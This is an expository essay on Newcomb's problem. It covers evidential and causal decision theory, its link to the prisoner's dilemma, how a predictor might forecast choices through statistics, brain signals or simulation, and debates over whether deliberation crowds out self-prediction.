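# Decisions predicted in advance: time order, simultaneity and simulated copies

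## A choice that someone has already predicted

Decision theory is the study of how people should choose, given what they believe and want. Most of it assumes that an act matters because of what happens afterwards. Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment that challenges this assumption. Someone must choose between two options whose value depends on a forecast of that choice, and the forecaster has already acted on the forecast. Philosophers have disagreed about the right answer since 1969.

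According to the French chapter *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre* (2026), William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the problem in 1960 while thinking about the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in game theory. Newcomb never published it, but a common friend, the physicist Martin Kruskal, passed it on to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who published the first analysis in 1969. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) recall from conversation that Newcomb himself would take one box because he saw no point in fighting "a God-like being".

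### The boxes

The order of events matters in the problem that *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes. A Predictor first examines the chooser, and perhaps the chooser's history, and forecasts what the chooser will do. The Predictor then puts $1,000 in a transparent box, whatever the forecast. It puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if it forecasts that the chooser will take only that box, and nothing if it forecasts that the chooser will take both. Nobody changes the contents after that. The chooser then goes into another room, with pencil, paper and plenty of time, to decide whether to take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The chooser knows everything about the arrangement except the forecast.

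| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Several further conditions keep the puzzle from becoming easier. The Predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. The chooser cares only about the money from this one occasion, because someone who expected to meet the Predictor again would have an ordinary reason to build up a record of one-boxing. The chooser is free to reconsider after the Predictor has filled the boxes, and may decide against a first inclination. The Predictor's accuracy, R, is the probability that the prediction matches the choice, and it is the same whether the chooser takes one box or two. R need not equal 1. Nozick described a being who is almost certainly right, and Newcomb did not insist on perfection either.

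Neal adds a condition that most versions of the problem leave unstated, that the chooser should have no private knowledge that makes the prediction seem more or less reliable in their own case. A quiz-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, which Neal criticizes, violates this condition. An oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes. She can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides, and her decision tells her nothing more about it. People who disagree about the standard problem mostly agree that someone in her position should take both boxes.

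### Two ways of working out the answer

A credence is a person's degree of belief in something, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. To find the expected utility of an act, we list the states the world might be in, multiply the utility of the act's outcome in each state (how good it would be) by a probability for that state, and add up the products. If one act dominates another, meaning that it leads to a better outcome in every state listed, it seems that we can compare them without using the probabilities.

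Dominance reasoning is safe only when the states are independent of the acts. *Causal Decision Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a student who reasons that she will either pass the exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that she should therefore not study. She ignores the effect of studying on whether she passes. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the two main schools of decision theory disagree about which kind of independence is required. Evidential theorists require probabilistic independence, meaning that supposing one performs the act does not change one's credence in the state. Causal theorists require causal independence, meaning that the act has no influence on the state. The student's states fail both tests, so both schools reject her reasoning. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction is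 causally independent of the choice but not probabilistically independent of it.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Its followers weight each outcome by their credence in the state on the supposition that they perform the act. Supposing that the chooser takes one box, the probability that the million is there is R. Supposing that the chooser takes two, it is 1 − R. If utility goes up in proportion to money, the sums are these:

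One box: R × 1,000,000

Two boxes: (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

At an accuracy of R = 0.9, the evidential expected value is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. The two are equal at R = 0.5005, so one-boxing has the higher expected value even if the Predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. Neal notes that if the large prize were only ten times the small one, the threshold would still be only 0.55. People's intuitions may not match these calculations. Nozick presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everybody would take both boxes, although the expected value is then $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for two. Neal thinks Nozick misjudged people and that many would take one.

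Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects one expects to be best. The chooser's act has no effect on what is in the opaque box, so a causal theorist uses the same credence for both acts. Call it q, the chooser's credence that the million is there:

One box: q × 1,000,000

Two boxes: q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing dominates because it comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of q. R does not appear in either line, so a chooser who follows CDT takes both boxes at every level of accuracy, even when they fully expect the opaque box to be empty. Two-boxers, who as Nozick pointed out are not trying to outwit anyone, expect to leave with $1,000 and still hold that taking both boxes is right, since they would have left with nothing by taking only the opaque box.

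The dominance disappears if the two states are described as "the Predictor is right" and "the Predictor is wrong". Gardner printed a long commentary by Nozick that includes this version in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, his March 1974 column in *Scientific American*. Two-boxing brings $1,000 in the first state and $1,001,000 in the second, while one-boxing brings $1,000,000 and $0, so neither act is better in both. The forecast is also assumed to be equally accurate whichever act the chooser performs. This suggests a rule that one may argue from dominance only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. Nozick had formulated this rule in his original essay, and then rejected it because of cases like the following.

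Nozick described a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills people in their mid-thirties and also inclines them towards scholarship; the other did not. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should therefore play baseball, since his paternity was fixed long ago and his career has no effect on it. Nozick concluded that probabilistic dependence is not enough to set dominance aside, because what counts is whether the act influences the state. He also warned that whatever makes one case clear and a parallel case difficult might also be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who relies on the parallel needs to explain why it is not.

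In the commentary, Nozick responded to readers who had written in after Gardner first described the problem in July 1973. Of the first 148 who tried to resolve it, 89 would take only the opaque box and 37 would take both. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four argued that no such predictor could exist, and five proposed to cheat. Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. In a 2020 survey, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one. Some of Gardner's correspondents said their choice would depend on when the Predictor made the forecast. If the forecast came after they had begun to think about the problem, they would try to settle on one box so that the Predictor could detect this. (A few hoped to change their minds at the last minute, but Nozick remarked that they were underestimating the Predictor.) If the forecast came before they had thought about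 the problem at all, they would take both.

### The same structure without a Predictor

In the prisoner's dilemma, two people who are kept apart each choose whether to cooperate with the other or defect. In the original story, they are suspects who can keep silent or testify. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) make them identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who reason about decisions in very similar ways. Theodora has to decide twice in their example. If she decided only once, the payoffs would be as follows, with Dorothea's first in each pair.

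| | Theodora cooperates | Theodora defects |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Dorothea defects | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Defection dominates for Dorothea, because she gets 5 instead of 3 if her twin Theodora cooperates, and 2 instead of 0 if Theodora defects. The same is true for Theodora, so if both defect they get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Strangers would face the same dilemma, but because the twins are alike, Dorothea's choice is also good evidence of Theodora's, even though they have no contact and neither can affect what the other does. Suppose Dorothea's credence that they will choose alike is m, whichever option she chooses. On the evidential calculation, cooperating is worth 3m to her and defecting is worth 5(1 − m) + 2m, or 5 − 3m. Cooperating is therefore better when m exceeds 5/6, and if she is certain they will match, she compares 3 with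 2. On the causal calculation, defecting is better by 2 at every value of m.

Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, described the prisoners' dilemma as a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem. Newcomb's problem has one person whose choice is predictable, and Brams made the same assumption about both players in the dilemma, casting one as a leader and the other as a follower.

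The philosopher David Lewis went further and argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the prisoners' dilemma and Newcomb's problem are a single problem. In his version of the dilemma, which uses Newcomb's payoffs, each prisoner may take or leave a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves theirs. As in Newcomb's problem, nothing a prisoner now does causally affects whether that prisoner gets the million. The only remaining difference is that the million depends on a prediction in Newcomb's problem and on what another person does in the dilemma.

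Lewis removed that difference in stages. He observed that a prediction need not come in advance, since people credit a new theory with "predicting" facts already on record. Newcomb's problem requires that the chooser have no effect on the forecast. Making the forecast early is one good way to ensure this, but a forecast made at the same time as the choice, or even later, would do as well if the chooser could not influence it. No one has to form a belief about what the chooser will do, either. The million need only depend on some process whose result could have supported a forecast. One such process is to put a replica of the chooser in a replica of the situation and see what it does. The most readily available replica is another person facing the same choice. The fellow prisoner therefore fills the Predictor's role without predicting anything, and it makes no difference which of the two acts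 first.

The two conceptions of rationality can conflict even when the replica is a poor one. Lewis let r stand for the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one, and showed that they conflict whenever the average estimated reliability of the process is above (1 + r)/2. For a thousand and a million, this gives 0.5005 again. The same formula applies to the twins. Defecting always adds 2 to a twin's payoff and the other's cooperation always adds 3, so r is 2/3 and the threshold is 5/6, as before. Ordinary prisoners with ordinary stakes may well not be reliable enough predictors of each other to reach such a threshold, and then followers of both theories defect. Lewis would take the thousand in either story, however alike the two prisoners were. He claimed only that anyone who one-boxes because the Predictor is reliable has the same reason to cooperate with a like-minded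 partner.

Woodward's *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem* (2006) rejects the claim that the two problems are the same. Neal places the dilemma closer to an "impersonal" relative of Newcomb's problem than to the standard version, though he would defect in the dilemma and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Wolpert and Benford, who think that one-boxers and two-boxers are solving two different games, support Lewis's point about timing. They also find that the paradox is unchanged if the prediction comes after the choice.

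If the same difficulty arises when the forecast comes after the choice, or when there is no forecast, then time order is not what makes these cases hard. One remaining question is whether a choice can bear on anything besides what it causes, once someone has predicted it and acted on the prediction. In Newcomb's problem, the one-boxer treats the million as still at stake in the decision, while the two-boxer treats it as already won or lost.

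The number of choices is also unclear. When a person and an exact copy face the same problem, one can describe them as making a single decision that takes effect in two places, as deciding simultaneously, or as deciding one after the other. The description affects the advice. If Dorothea and Theodora make a single decision, they get 3 each by cooperating or 2 each by defecting, so cooperating is plainly better. If they make two decisions, each gets 2 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does.

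## How others can know a choice before the chooser does

In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) describes years of lunches with his wife at a restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then always order the same small plate of stuffed chillies. His wife knew all along what he would order, without any theory of the brain, because she had watched him make the same choice many times.

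A Predictor in Newcomb's problem has no record of a person's earlier choices, since each person faces the boxes only once. It has to base its forecast on something else, such as the choices of other people, signals in the chooser's brain, or a simulation of the chooser's thinking. These methods differ considerably in how accurate they can be and how early they can produce a forecast.

### The choices of other people

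Neal argues that someone with plenty of money and few scruples could already run a genuine Newcomb problem by sorting people into categories based on ordinary facts about them. One of Neal's categories consists of people who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course, are less than 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. Four yes-or-no attributes like these produce 16 categories. An attribute can help predict the choice even if it doesn't influence it. Height probably has little influence, but shorter people are more likely to be women, and women may choose differently from men.

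The Predictor also needs to know how often the people in each category take one box. Asking them is unreliable, because people often choose differently when the money is real. Neal's Predictor therefore deceives a sample of people, telling them that they face a Predictor of accuracy R and perhaps bribing others to vouch for it, and watches what they choose. If their choices are less predictable than that, the Predictor starts again with new people and a lower R. Once the stated accuracy matches the accuracy that the data support, the Predictor can stop lying, and later choosers will have good evidence for a true belief about its accuracy. Neal admits that the two might not match at any value above 0.5005, the accuracy at which evidential and causal decision theory begin to disagree. He thinks this unlikely, because he sees little reason for people to become less predictable as the stated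 accuracy falls.

Suppose that 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the Predictor always predicts the majority choice of the chooser's group, it correctly predicts 89% of the two-boxers but only 73% of the one-boxers, whereas R is supposed to be the same for both. The Predictor can equalize the two rates by predicting one-boxing for everybody in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger group. Its accuracy is then 77.0% for both, the most that these two groups allow. In another of Neal's examples, with three groups, the maximum is 70.7%.

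A 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gives some idea of what real data might look like. Their 40 participants first answered several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas. The experimenters then told them that a program developed at MIT had analysed their answers and predicted what they would do in a final problem, which had the structure of Newcomb's. They claimed that 92% of earlier one-boxers had found the large prize, compared with 17% of two-boxers. The program did not exist, but 65% of the participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal points out that these figures are probably too high, since they chose the rule and measured its accuracy using the same 40 people. The prizes were also worth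 only about a dollar.

Adding more attributes should improve the predictions up to a point. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define more than a million categories, and the Predictor would have to observe hundreds of millions of people to count the one-boxers in each. A statistical model in which attributes interact only in pairs has 231 quantities to estimate, so a much smaller sample would be enough. But a sufficiently detailed description, such as one that includes the strength of each connection in the brain, will not closely match anybody the Predictor has data on, so other people's choices will no longer be much of a guide.

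The accuracy is also an average over the population, and an individual may have reason to expect a different figure. Suppose a Predictor has an overall accuracy of 0.7, and two groups make up 80% and 20% of the population. Neal calculates that choosers who know their own group, but have no idea which choice either group favours, should put the chance of a correct prediction at about 0.72 if they are in the larger group and about 0.63 if they are in the smaller. Choosers who do not know their group should still put it at 0.7. The Predictor can keep people from knowing their group by using categories that they cannot easily check, such as gene variants.

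The main advantage of this method is that it works long before the person chooses. Years before someone first hears of the boxes, the Predictor may know where they were born and what they studied.

### Signals in the brain

Experiments on the brain have forecast particular acts by particular people, but at much shorter range. In the best-known experiment, published by Benjamin Libet and colleagues in 1983, participants moved a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (EEG). They also watched a spot move round a clock face and reported where it had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. A slow build-up of electrical activity, called the readiness potential, preceded the movement. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013), an essay on physics and free will, puts the start of the build-up at up to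 a second and a half before the movement, and the conscious intention at perhaps half a second before. When participants had not planned the movement at all, the build-up began on average about 550 milliseconds before it and awareness came about 200 milliseconds before it, a gap of 350 milliseconds.

Libet's experiment does not show how accurately the signal predicts movement. The averages came from occasions when people moved, so they do not show how often the signal appears without a movement following. Libet acknowledged this gap. The signal also indicates at most that a movement is coming, whereas a Newcomb Predictor has to know which of two things a person will do.

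Chun Siong Soon and colleagues (2008) addressed the second problem. Their participants chose freely between two buttons while a scanner tracked blood flow in their brains (fMRI). From the scans, the researchers could predict four or more seconds in advance which button a person would press, but they were right only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Aaronson compares this with a simple program he wrote. It invited people to type the letters G and H in any order, and guessed the next letter from what the same person had usually typed after a similar sequence. It was right about 70% of the time without any information about the brain. Soon and colleagues did take precautions against such patterns, including long gaps between presses. Aaronson suggests testing the two methods directly against each other.

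Itzhak Fried, Roy Mukamel and Gabriel Kreiman (2011) recorded the activity of 1,019 individual neurons in 12 patients who had electrodes implanted in their brains for medical reasons. The patients made finger movements at times of their own choosing. The researchers used 256 neurons from the supplementary motor area, a region that helps to prepare movements, to predict a decision to move 700 milliseconds before the patient reported making it. Their accuracy on single trials was above 80%. This is much more accurate than Soon's result, but the lead is shorter, and the forecast was about whether a decision was imminent.

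The build-up of brain activity before a movement, called the readiness potential, may not reflect a decision. Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene (2012) proposed that when people have no particular reason to move now rather than later, the timing depends largely on random fluctuations in brain activity, and a movement follows when the activity happens to cross a threshold. Researchers align their recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity leading up to it. Because every recording in the average ends with a crossing, the average has to show a rise beforehand, even if nothing was decided until just before the crossing. Similar rises would often have died away without any movement, so if this account is right, the readiness potential is a much weaker basis for prediction than the averaged curves make it appear.

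The philosopher Peter Slezak has nevertheless suggested using such signals to build a real Newcomb Predictor. It would use EEG to detect a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the chooser became aware of it, and fill the box in the interval. Neal calls it "ridiculous" to allow less than half a second between prediction and choice. The short interval matters because, unlike in the standard problem, the chooser deliberates before the Predictor fills the box, so the deliberation can influence the signal and therefore the contents. A follower of causal decision theory would then have an ordinary causal reason to talk themselves into one-boxing, and the theory's conflict with evidential decision theory would largely disappear.

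The experiments also concern choices that people had no reason to make one way or the other, and it is unclear how far the results apply to someone deciding about a million dollars with pencil and paper. Aaronson thinks that what matters is how accurate a prediction is and how far ahead it is made. A forecast a minute ahead with 99% accuracy would be unsettling, but people knew long before brain scanners that human behaviour is somewhat predictable, and advertisers and demagogues exploit this.

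### Simulating the chooser

Neal thinks that an accuracy like 0.9999 would require the Predictor to simulate the chooser's thoughts in detail. Some people waver, and their final choice may depend on whether a certain memory surfaces or whether their pencil breaks during a calculation. A chooser might even decide to take one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. To predict that, the Predictor would have to know the phone number and know that the chooser would think of using it.

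Since a person can make the choice depend on almost anything they know or remember, predicting this one choice reliably seems to be as hard as predicting everything about them. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", by analogy with computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if a method of solving it could be used to solve every other problem in the class. A Predictor who could manage it would, on this view, need something so detailed that it amounted to a copy of the person. (Whether the copy should then wonder which of the two it is becomes important later.)

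In Neal's version, the Predictor scans the chooser's brain and body in the examination room. A computer then simulates the chooser's deliberation faster than real time, and the Predictor fills the boxes before the chooser enters the second room. The computer has to simulate that room and its contents as well, so the room must be sealed off from outside influences that the simulation would miss. If the computer is too slow, the Predictor could in principle slow the chooser down by placing them in a strong gravitational field. Nobody today can scan or simulate a person in this way.

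Under classical physics, nothing would rule it out in principle, since measurements could be as precise as one liked without disturbing the chooser. Quantum physics has a rule against copying, the no-cloning theorem. According to this theorem, no physical procedure can take a system in an unknown quantum state and produce two systems in that same state. The proof is short. The simplest quantum system, a qubit, can be in a state written |0⟩, in a state written |1⟩, or in a combination of them, α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the numbers α and β determine how likely a measurement is to give each result. Suppose that a machine copies the two basic states correctly, turning |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum processes are linear, meaning that their effect on a combination is the same combination of their effects on its parts. The machine must therefore turn the qubit into

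α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩

Two real copies would be

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩

These differ unless α or β is zero. Measuring the qubit first does not help, because a measurement gives a single 0 or 1 and destroys the rest of the information.

A perfect copy of a human being is therefore impossible, but the Predictor only needs one that makes the same choice. Whether such a copy is possible depends on how sensitive human thought is to microscopic detail, which nobody knows. Neal guesses that a simulation could be good enough to be conscious and very like the original, but that for some people it would still make a different choice fairly often. Aaronson also regards the question as open, and sets a demanding condition for quantum mechanics to make a choice unpredictable. The unknown quantum states that affect the brain must not come from anything that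 a predictor could have measured without disturbing it. For example, if light from the next room varied unpredictably because of a drifting laser, the predictor could measure the laser. Only states that trace back to the early universe, with no such object in between, would meet the condition. Aaronson says he is sceptical of the picture of freedom that he builds on this idea.

Ordinary quantum randomness would limit prediction in a different way. If someone's choice depended on a quantum event with known odds of 80 to 20, a Predictor who knew the person's complete state would still be wrong a fifth of the time.

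None of this prevents the Predictor from predicting a program on an ordinary digital computer. Engineers design these machines so that one can read and copy their state exactly, despite any quantum processes in the hardware. If the program's surroundings are also digital, so that it receives no input from outside, the Predictor can run a copy of both on a faster machine and find out with certainty what the original program will do. Neal notes that this would be easy, though he does not count it as the standard Newcomb problem, which is about human beings.

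### Why deciders cannot overtake themselves

Lloyd proves a limit on prediction that doesn't depend on quantum mechanics and applies even in a completely deterministic world. He considers "deciders", which take in a description of a problem and answer yes or no. He assumes that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could in principle simulate how they decide. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. It follows that no general method can tell whether a decider will ever reach a decision.

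That result depends on deciders having unlimited time to think, but real ones usually have a deadline. Lloyd's example is a dog that must fight if it has not decided in time to flee. He therefore allows each decider a maximum number of steps, T, which grows with the length of the problem and of the decider's own description, and he counts a failure to answer within T steps as a no. Every decision is then predictable in principle, because one can run the decider for T steps. This leaves open whether a general method could get the answer any faster.

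Lloyd uses a diagonal argument, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns had applied to computing time in 1965. We give every decider a number and every problem a number, and imagine a table of all their answers, which might begin like this:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |

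Suppose some method could work out any entry in the table within the time limit. We could then use it to build a contrary decider. Given problem 1, the contrary decider works out what decider 1 answers to problem 1 and gives the opposite answer. It does the same with decider 2 on problem 2, and so on down the diagonal. In this table, its answers would begin no, yes, no. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so the contrary decider also meets the deadline and must have its own row in the table, say row 500. But then on problem 500 it must give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible, so no such method exists. Any method that is right about every decider must sometimes take more steps than the decider itself.

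In *Uncomputability and free will*, Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth (2012) give a similar argument about an agent who does the opposite of whatever a program predicts. They take it to support the view that free will is something outside physics. The argument does not support this view, because if the predicting program existed, the contrary agent would be an ordinary program too. The agent defeats the prediction only because it can consult the predicting program.

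Lloyd applies his result to deciders that can simulate others and themselves. Such a decider cannot have a general method for learning its own decisions that is faster than making them. To simulate itself, it has to do all the work of deciding plus the work of running the simulation. Lloyd thinks people feel free because, even if their decisions are fully determined, they generally have to make them to learn what they are.

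Someone else can still know a decision before the person making it does, because the theorem concerns the number of steps a prediction takes, not how long they take. If a simulation needs ten times as many steps as the person it simulates, but runs on a machine that takes steps a thousand times as fast, it would finish an hour's deliberation in 36 seconds. Lloyd accepts this, and imagines how demoralizing it would be for a computer to present you with your own hard-won decision before you had reached it. Aaronson makes the same point about two people, Alice and Bob. Even if Bob has difficulty predicting himself, Alice can predict him with only slightly more computing power than he has. She can prove that she knew his choice by sealing her written prediction in an envelope for him to open after he has chosen.

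The theorem also does not imply that any particular decider is hard to predict. It shows that every fast method fails for some decider on some problem, and the failures might be confined to odd cases such as the contrary decider. A thermostat is a decider in Lloyd's sense, and anyone who knows the temperature and the setting can predict it. A program might calculate for an hour and then answer yes regardless of the result, and someone who examined its code could prove this without running it. Lloyd writes that those who want to predict our decisions must put in at least as much effort as we do "on average", but his diagonal argument establishes only that they must sometimes do so. He also mentions that methods allowed some mistakes can achieve lower and lower failure rates. A Newcomb Predictor is allowed mistakes, and it has to predict only the people who actually face the problem.

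### Whether predicting a deliberation means repeating it

A prediction that arrives in time still raises the question of what went into it. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, imagine an emotional cook named John Smith, who chooses his breakfast each morning from thousands of possibilities. On some mornings he thinks of his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One night, scientists scan his apartment, including his brain, and lock the data in a safe with a powerful computer that will simulate what happens next. In the morning John thinks of his wife and makes the omelette, and the simulation produces the same choice.

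If the computer finishes before breakfast, the scientists can tell John that they knew what he would do before he had thought of his wife. If it finishes later, they can still tell him that his thoughts that morning had no effect on what happened in the safe. Krumm and Müller argue that John should be equally worried, or equally unworried, in both cases, so the speed of the prediction cannot matter. His worry should depend on whether anything in the computer corresponded to his thoughts about his wife. If the computer reached the answer without anything like those thoughts, John might doubt that they were the source of his choice. If it had to reproduce them, the process he regards as himself also took place in the safe, and he can still regard himself as the source.

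They call this property computational sourcehood. A process has it if reproducing its outputs typically requires an almost exact, step-by-step simulation of everything relevant in the process, however long that takes. They conjecture that most computations have it. More precisely, they conjecture that a universal machine, which can reproduce the output of any other machine from a description of it, will do this for most machines by simulating them step by step.

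The conjecture is about machines that reproduce another machine's output exactly for every input, so it would apply to a Predictor that can get a person's choices right whatever the circumstances. If the conjecture is true, such a Predictor would usually have to run through the person's deliberation, and the reasoning that leads to the choice would have taken place once before the chooser began. Lloyd's wife, by contrast, could predict his lunch without going through the menu as he did, and Neal's statistical Predictor reproduces nobody's reasoning.

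Krumm and Müller have not proved the conjecture, and much of their paper is about how difficult it is to state. The universal machines in textbooks do work step by step, and one can easily read off the simulated machine's state as they run. But this cannot be true of every universal machine and every machine it simulates. Some machines do pointless work, such as calculating an enormous prime number and then stopping without any output, and a universal machine could be designed to recognize them and stop at once. The conjecture therefore has to be about most machines, or about a sufficiently varied set of them.

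It is also hard to define what it means for one machine to contain a simulation of another. The natural definition requires a simple rule that translates the state of the first into the state of the second. If the rule may do too much, even a machine that only counts qualifies as a simulation of everything, because the rule can take the count as input and run the other machine for that many steps. Limiting the rule to a short running time does not prevent this. A strict definition of simplicity, however, can exclude real simulations. Krumm and Müller describe a universal machine that simulates others faithfully, step by step, but keeps the parts it is not using encrypted, so no simple rule could read the simulation.

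They suggest that the translation should instead preserve structure, so that small differences between states of the simulated machine correspond to small differences in the simulating machine. They do not settle whether the conjecture is true under such a definition. Even if it were proved, it would apply to a person like John only if his mind is a typical computation in the relevant sense, which would need a separate argument.

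## Deciding while knowing, or being told, what one will do

After enough lunches in Santa Fe, Lloyd could presumably have predicted his order as well as his wife did. Some philosophers, including Isaac Levi, think he could not rationally have made this prediction while he was still choosing. Levi's slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction."

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes two versions of the claim. The weak thesis is that people making a choice do not assign any of their options a probability of 0 or 1, so they are never certain what they will choose. The strong thesis is that they do not assign their options any probability at all, so someone choosing from a menu cannot even think it 70% likely that she will have the fish. Both theses concern only the choice she is making now. Levi allows her to assign probabilities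 to what she will choose next week, just as she does to what other people will choose.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, accepts both theses with some amendments. He thinks the weak thesis should require only that every option remain a serious possibility, since something can have probability 0 without being ruled out. (In an endless series of fair coin tosses, the share of heads could fail to approach one half, though the probability of this is 0.) He also claims that a chooser should not have credences about their own options if credences are to play their usual role in decisions, but he does not think such credences are impossible or incoherent in themselves.

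The strong thesis affects more than the chooser's own acts. In Newcomb's problem, let p be the chooser's credence that they will take one box, and q their credence that the million is there. Then

q = pR + (1 − p)(1 − R), so p = (q − (1 − R)) / (2R − 1)

If R is 0.9 and q, the chooser's credence about the money, is 0.26, then p, their credence about their own choice, must be 0.2. A definite credence about the money therefore commits the chooser to one about their choice, and the strong thesis rules out both. Two-boxers don't need q, because their argument works whatever its value. One-boxers need only the probability of each forecast given each choice, which R provides. Rabinowicz thinks that a person can have these conditional probabilities without having a probability for the choice itself. Levi, however, takes the Predictor's reliability to be the probability of each choice given each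 forecast. To calculate the probability of each forecast given each choice from this, the chooser would also need probabilities for the forecasts, and these would commit them to credences about the choice. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem.

### Bets on one's own acts

Suppose a ticket pays $200 if it rains, and someone would be equally willing to buy or sell it for $90. Their betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 0.45, and many decision theorists identify this rate with their credence. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that nobody has a betting rate for an act they are choosing. Imagine a woman who would rather stay in than go out, but would go out for anything over $4. A ticket that costs $10 and pays $15 if she goes out would gain her $5, so she should buy it and go out. A ticket that costs $4 and pays $6 if she goes out would gain her only $2, so she should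 refuse it. The ratio of price to prize is two-thirds in both cases, but her decision depends on the gain, so no ratio measures her belief that she will go out.

Rabinowicz points out that she should buy the first ticket only if she is sure that she will then go out, and this is the kind of certainty the weak thesis forbids. A milder version of the argument avoids this problem. The offer of a ticket makes her more likely to go out, so it changes the credence it was supposed to measure. But this is also true of a bet on what she will do next Tuesday, and Levi does not object to credences about that. A defender could imagine that she forgets the bet as soon as she makes it, so it cannot motivate her on Tuesday. But if she is deciding about the bet and the act together, she has no time to forget it.

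Levi's own argument begins with a woman who prefers going out to staying in. Someone offers her, for $100, a ticket that pays $100 if she goes out. Going out with the ticket leaves her as well off as going out without it, and better off than staying in, so she should be willing to pay $100 for it. Her betting rate for going out is therefore 1. If betting rates are credences, she is certain that she will go out, and by the weak thesis staying in is no longer an option for her. By the same reasoning, only rational options would ever be available to anyone, and the principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi avoids this conclusion by denying that she should have credences about her options.

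Rabinowicz replies that the agent's willingness to buy the ticket and go out does not show that she would buy the ticket considered on its own. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if he has doubts about changing lanes. Levi answers that, by assumption, the agent can simply choose to buy the ticket and go out, which leaves no room for doubt. He agrees that she can have credences about going out if she considers the bet on its own, because she is then not deliberating about whether to go out.

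The argument still depends on treating credences as betting rates, as Levi acknowledges. Rabinowicz accepts that choosers have no betting rates for their options and concludes that credences are something else. He describes an arrangement that could reveal them. The woman promises either to buy or to sell a ticket that costs C and pays S if she goes out. She has no idea which the other party will demand, so the promise gives her no reason to go out or to stay in. If her credence that she will go out is p, buying is worth pS − C to her and selling is worth C − pS. If she accepts the arrangement only when neither value is negative, she accepts only when C/S equals p. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so completely uncertain.

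### What the credences would be for

Spohn also argued, more simply, that people choose the act they like best however probable it is, so attributing such probabilities to them is pointless. Rabinowicz answers that a useless credence may still be harmless. If someone formed it last week on good evidence, starting to deliberate gives them no reason to give it up. The credence can also save effort, since there is little point in thinking hard about an unattractive option that one will almost certainly not take.

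In some decisions, the agent's credence about what they will do also affects which option looks better. In a case that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, a traveller must go to Aleppo or Damascus. Death has predicted which, and is waiting there. As the traveller inclines towards Aleppo, they become more confident that Death is in Aleppo, and Damascus looks better. They then incline towards Damascus, and Aleppo looks better. This is hard to describe without giving the traveller changing credences about where they will go.

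Alan Hájek, another critic of the strong thesis, argues that it would leave strange gaps in what people believe. Their credences about what they will choose would vanish when they began to deliberate and reappear when they finished. The gaps would also spread to beliefs about other things. If Hájek is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he chooses Iraq, he could have no credence about whether she will worry. Hájek also finds it odd that onlookers could have credences about his choice when he could not, since he usually knows more about his own intentions than they do.

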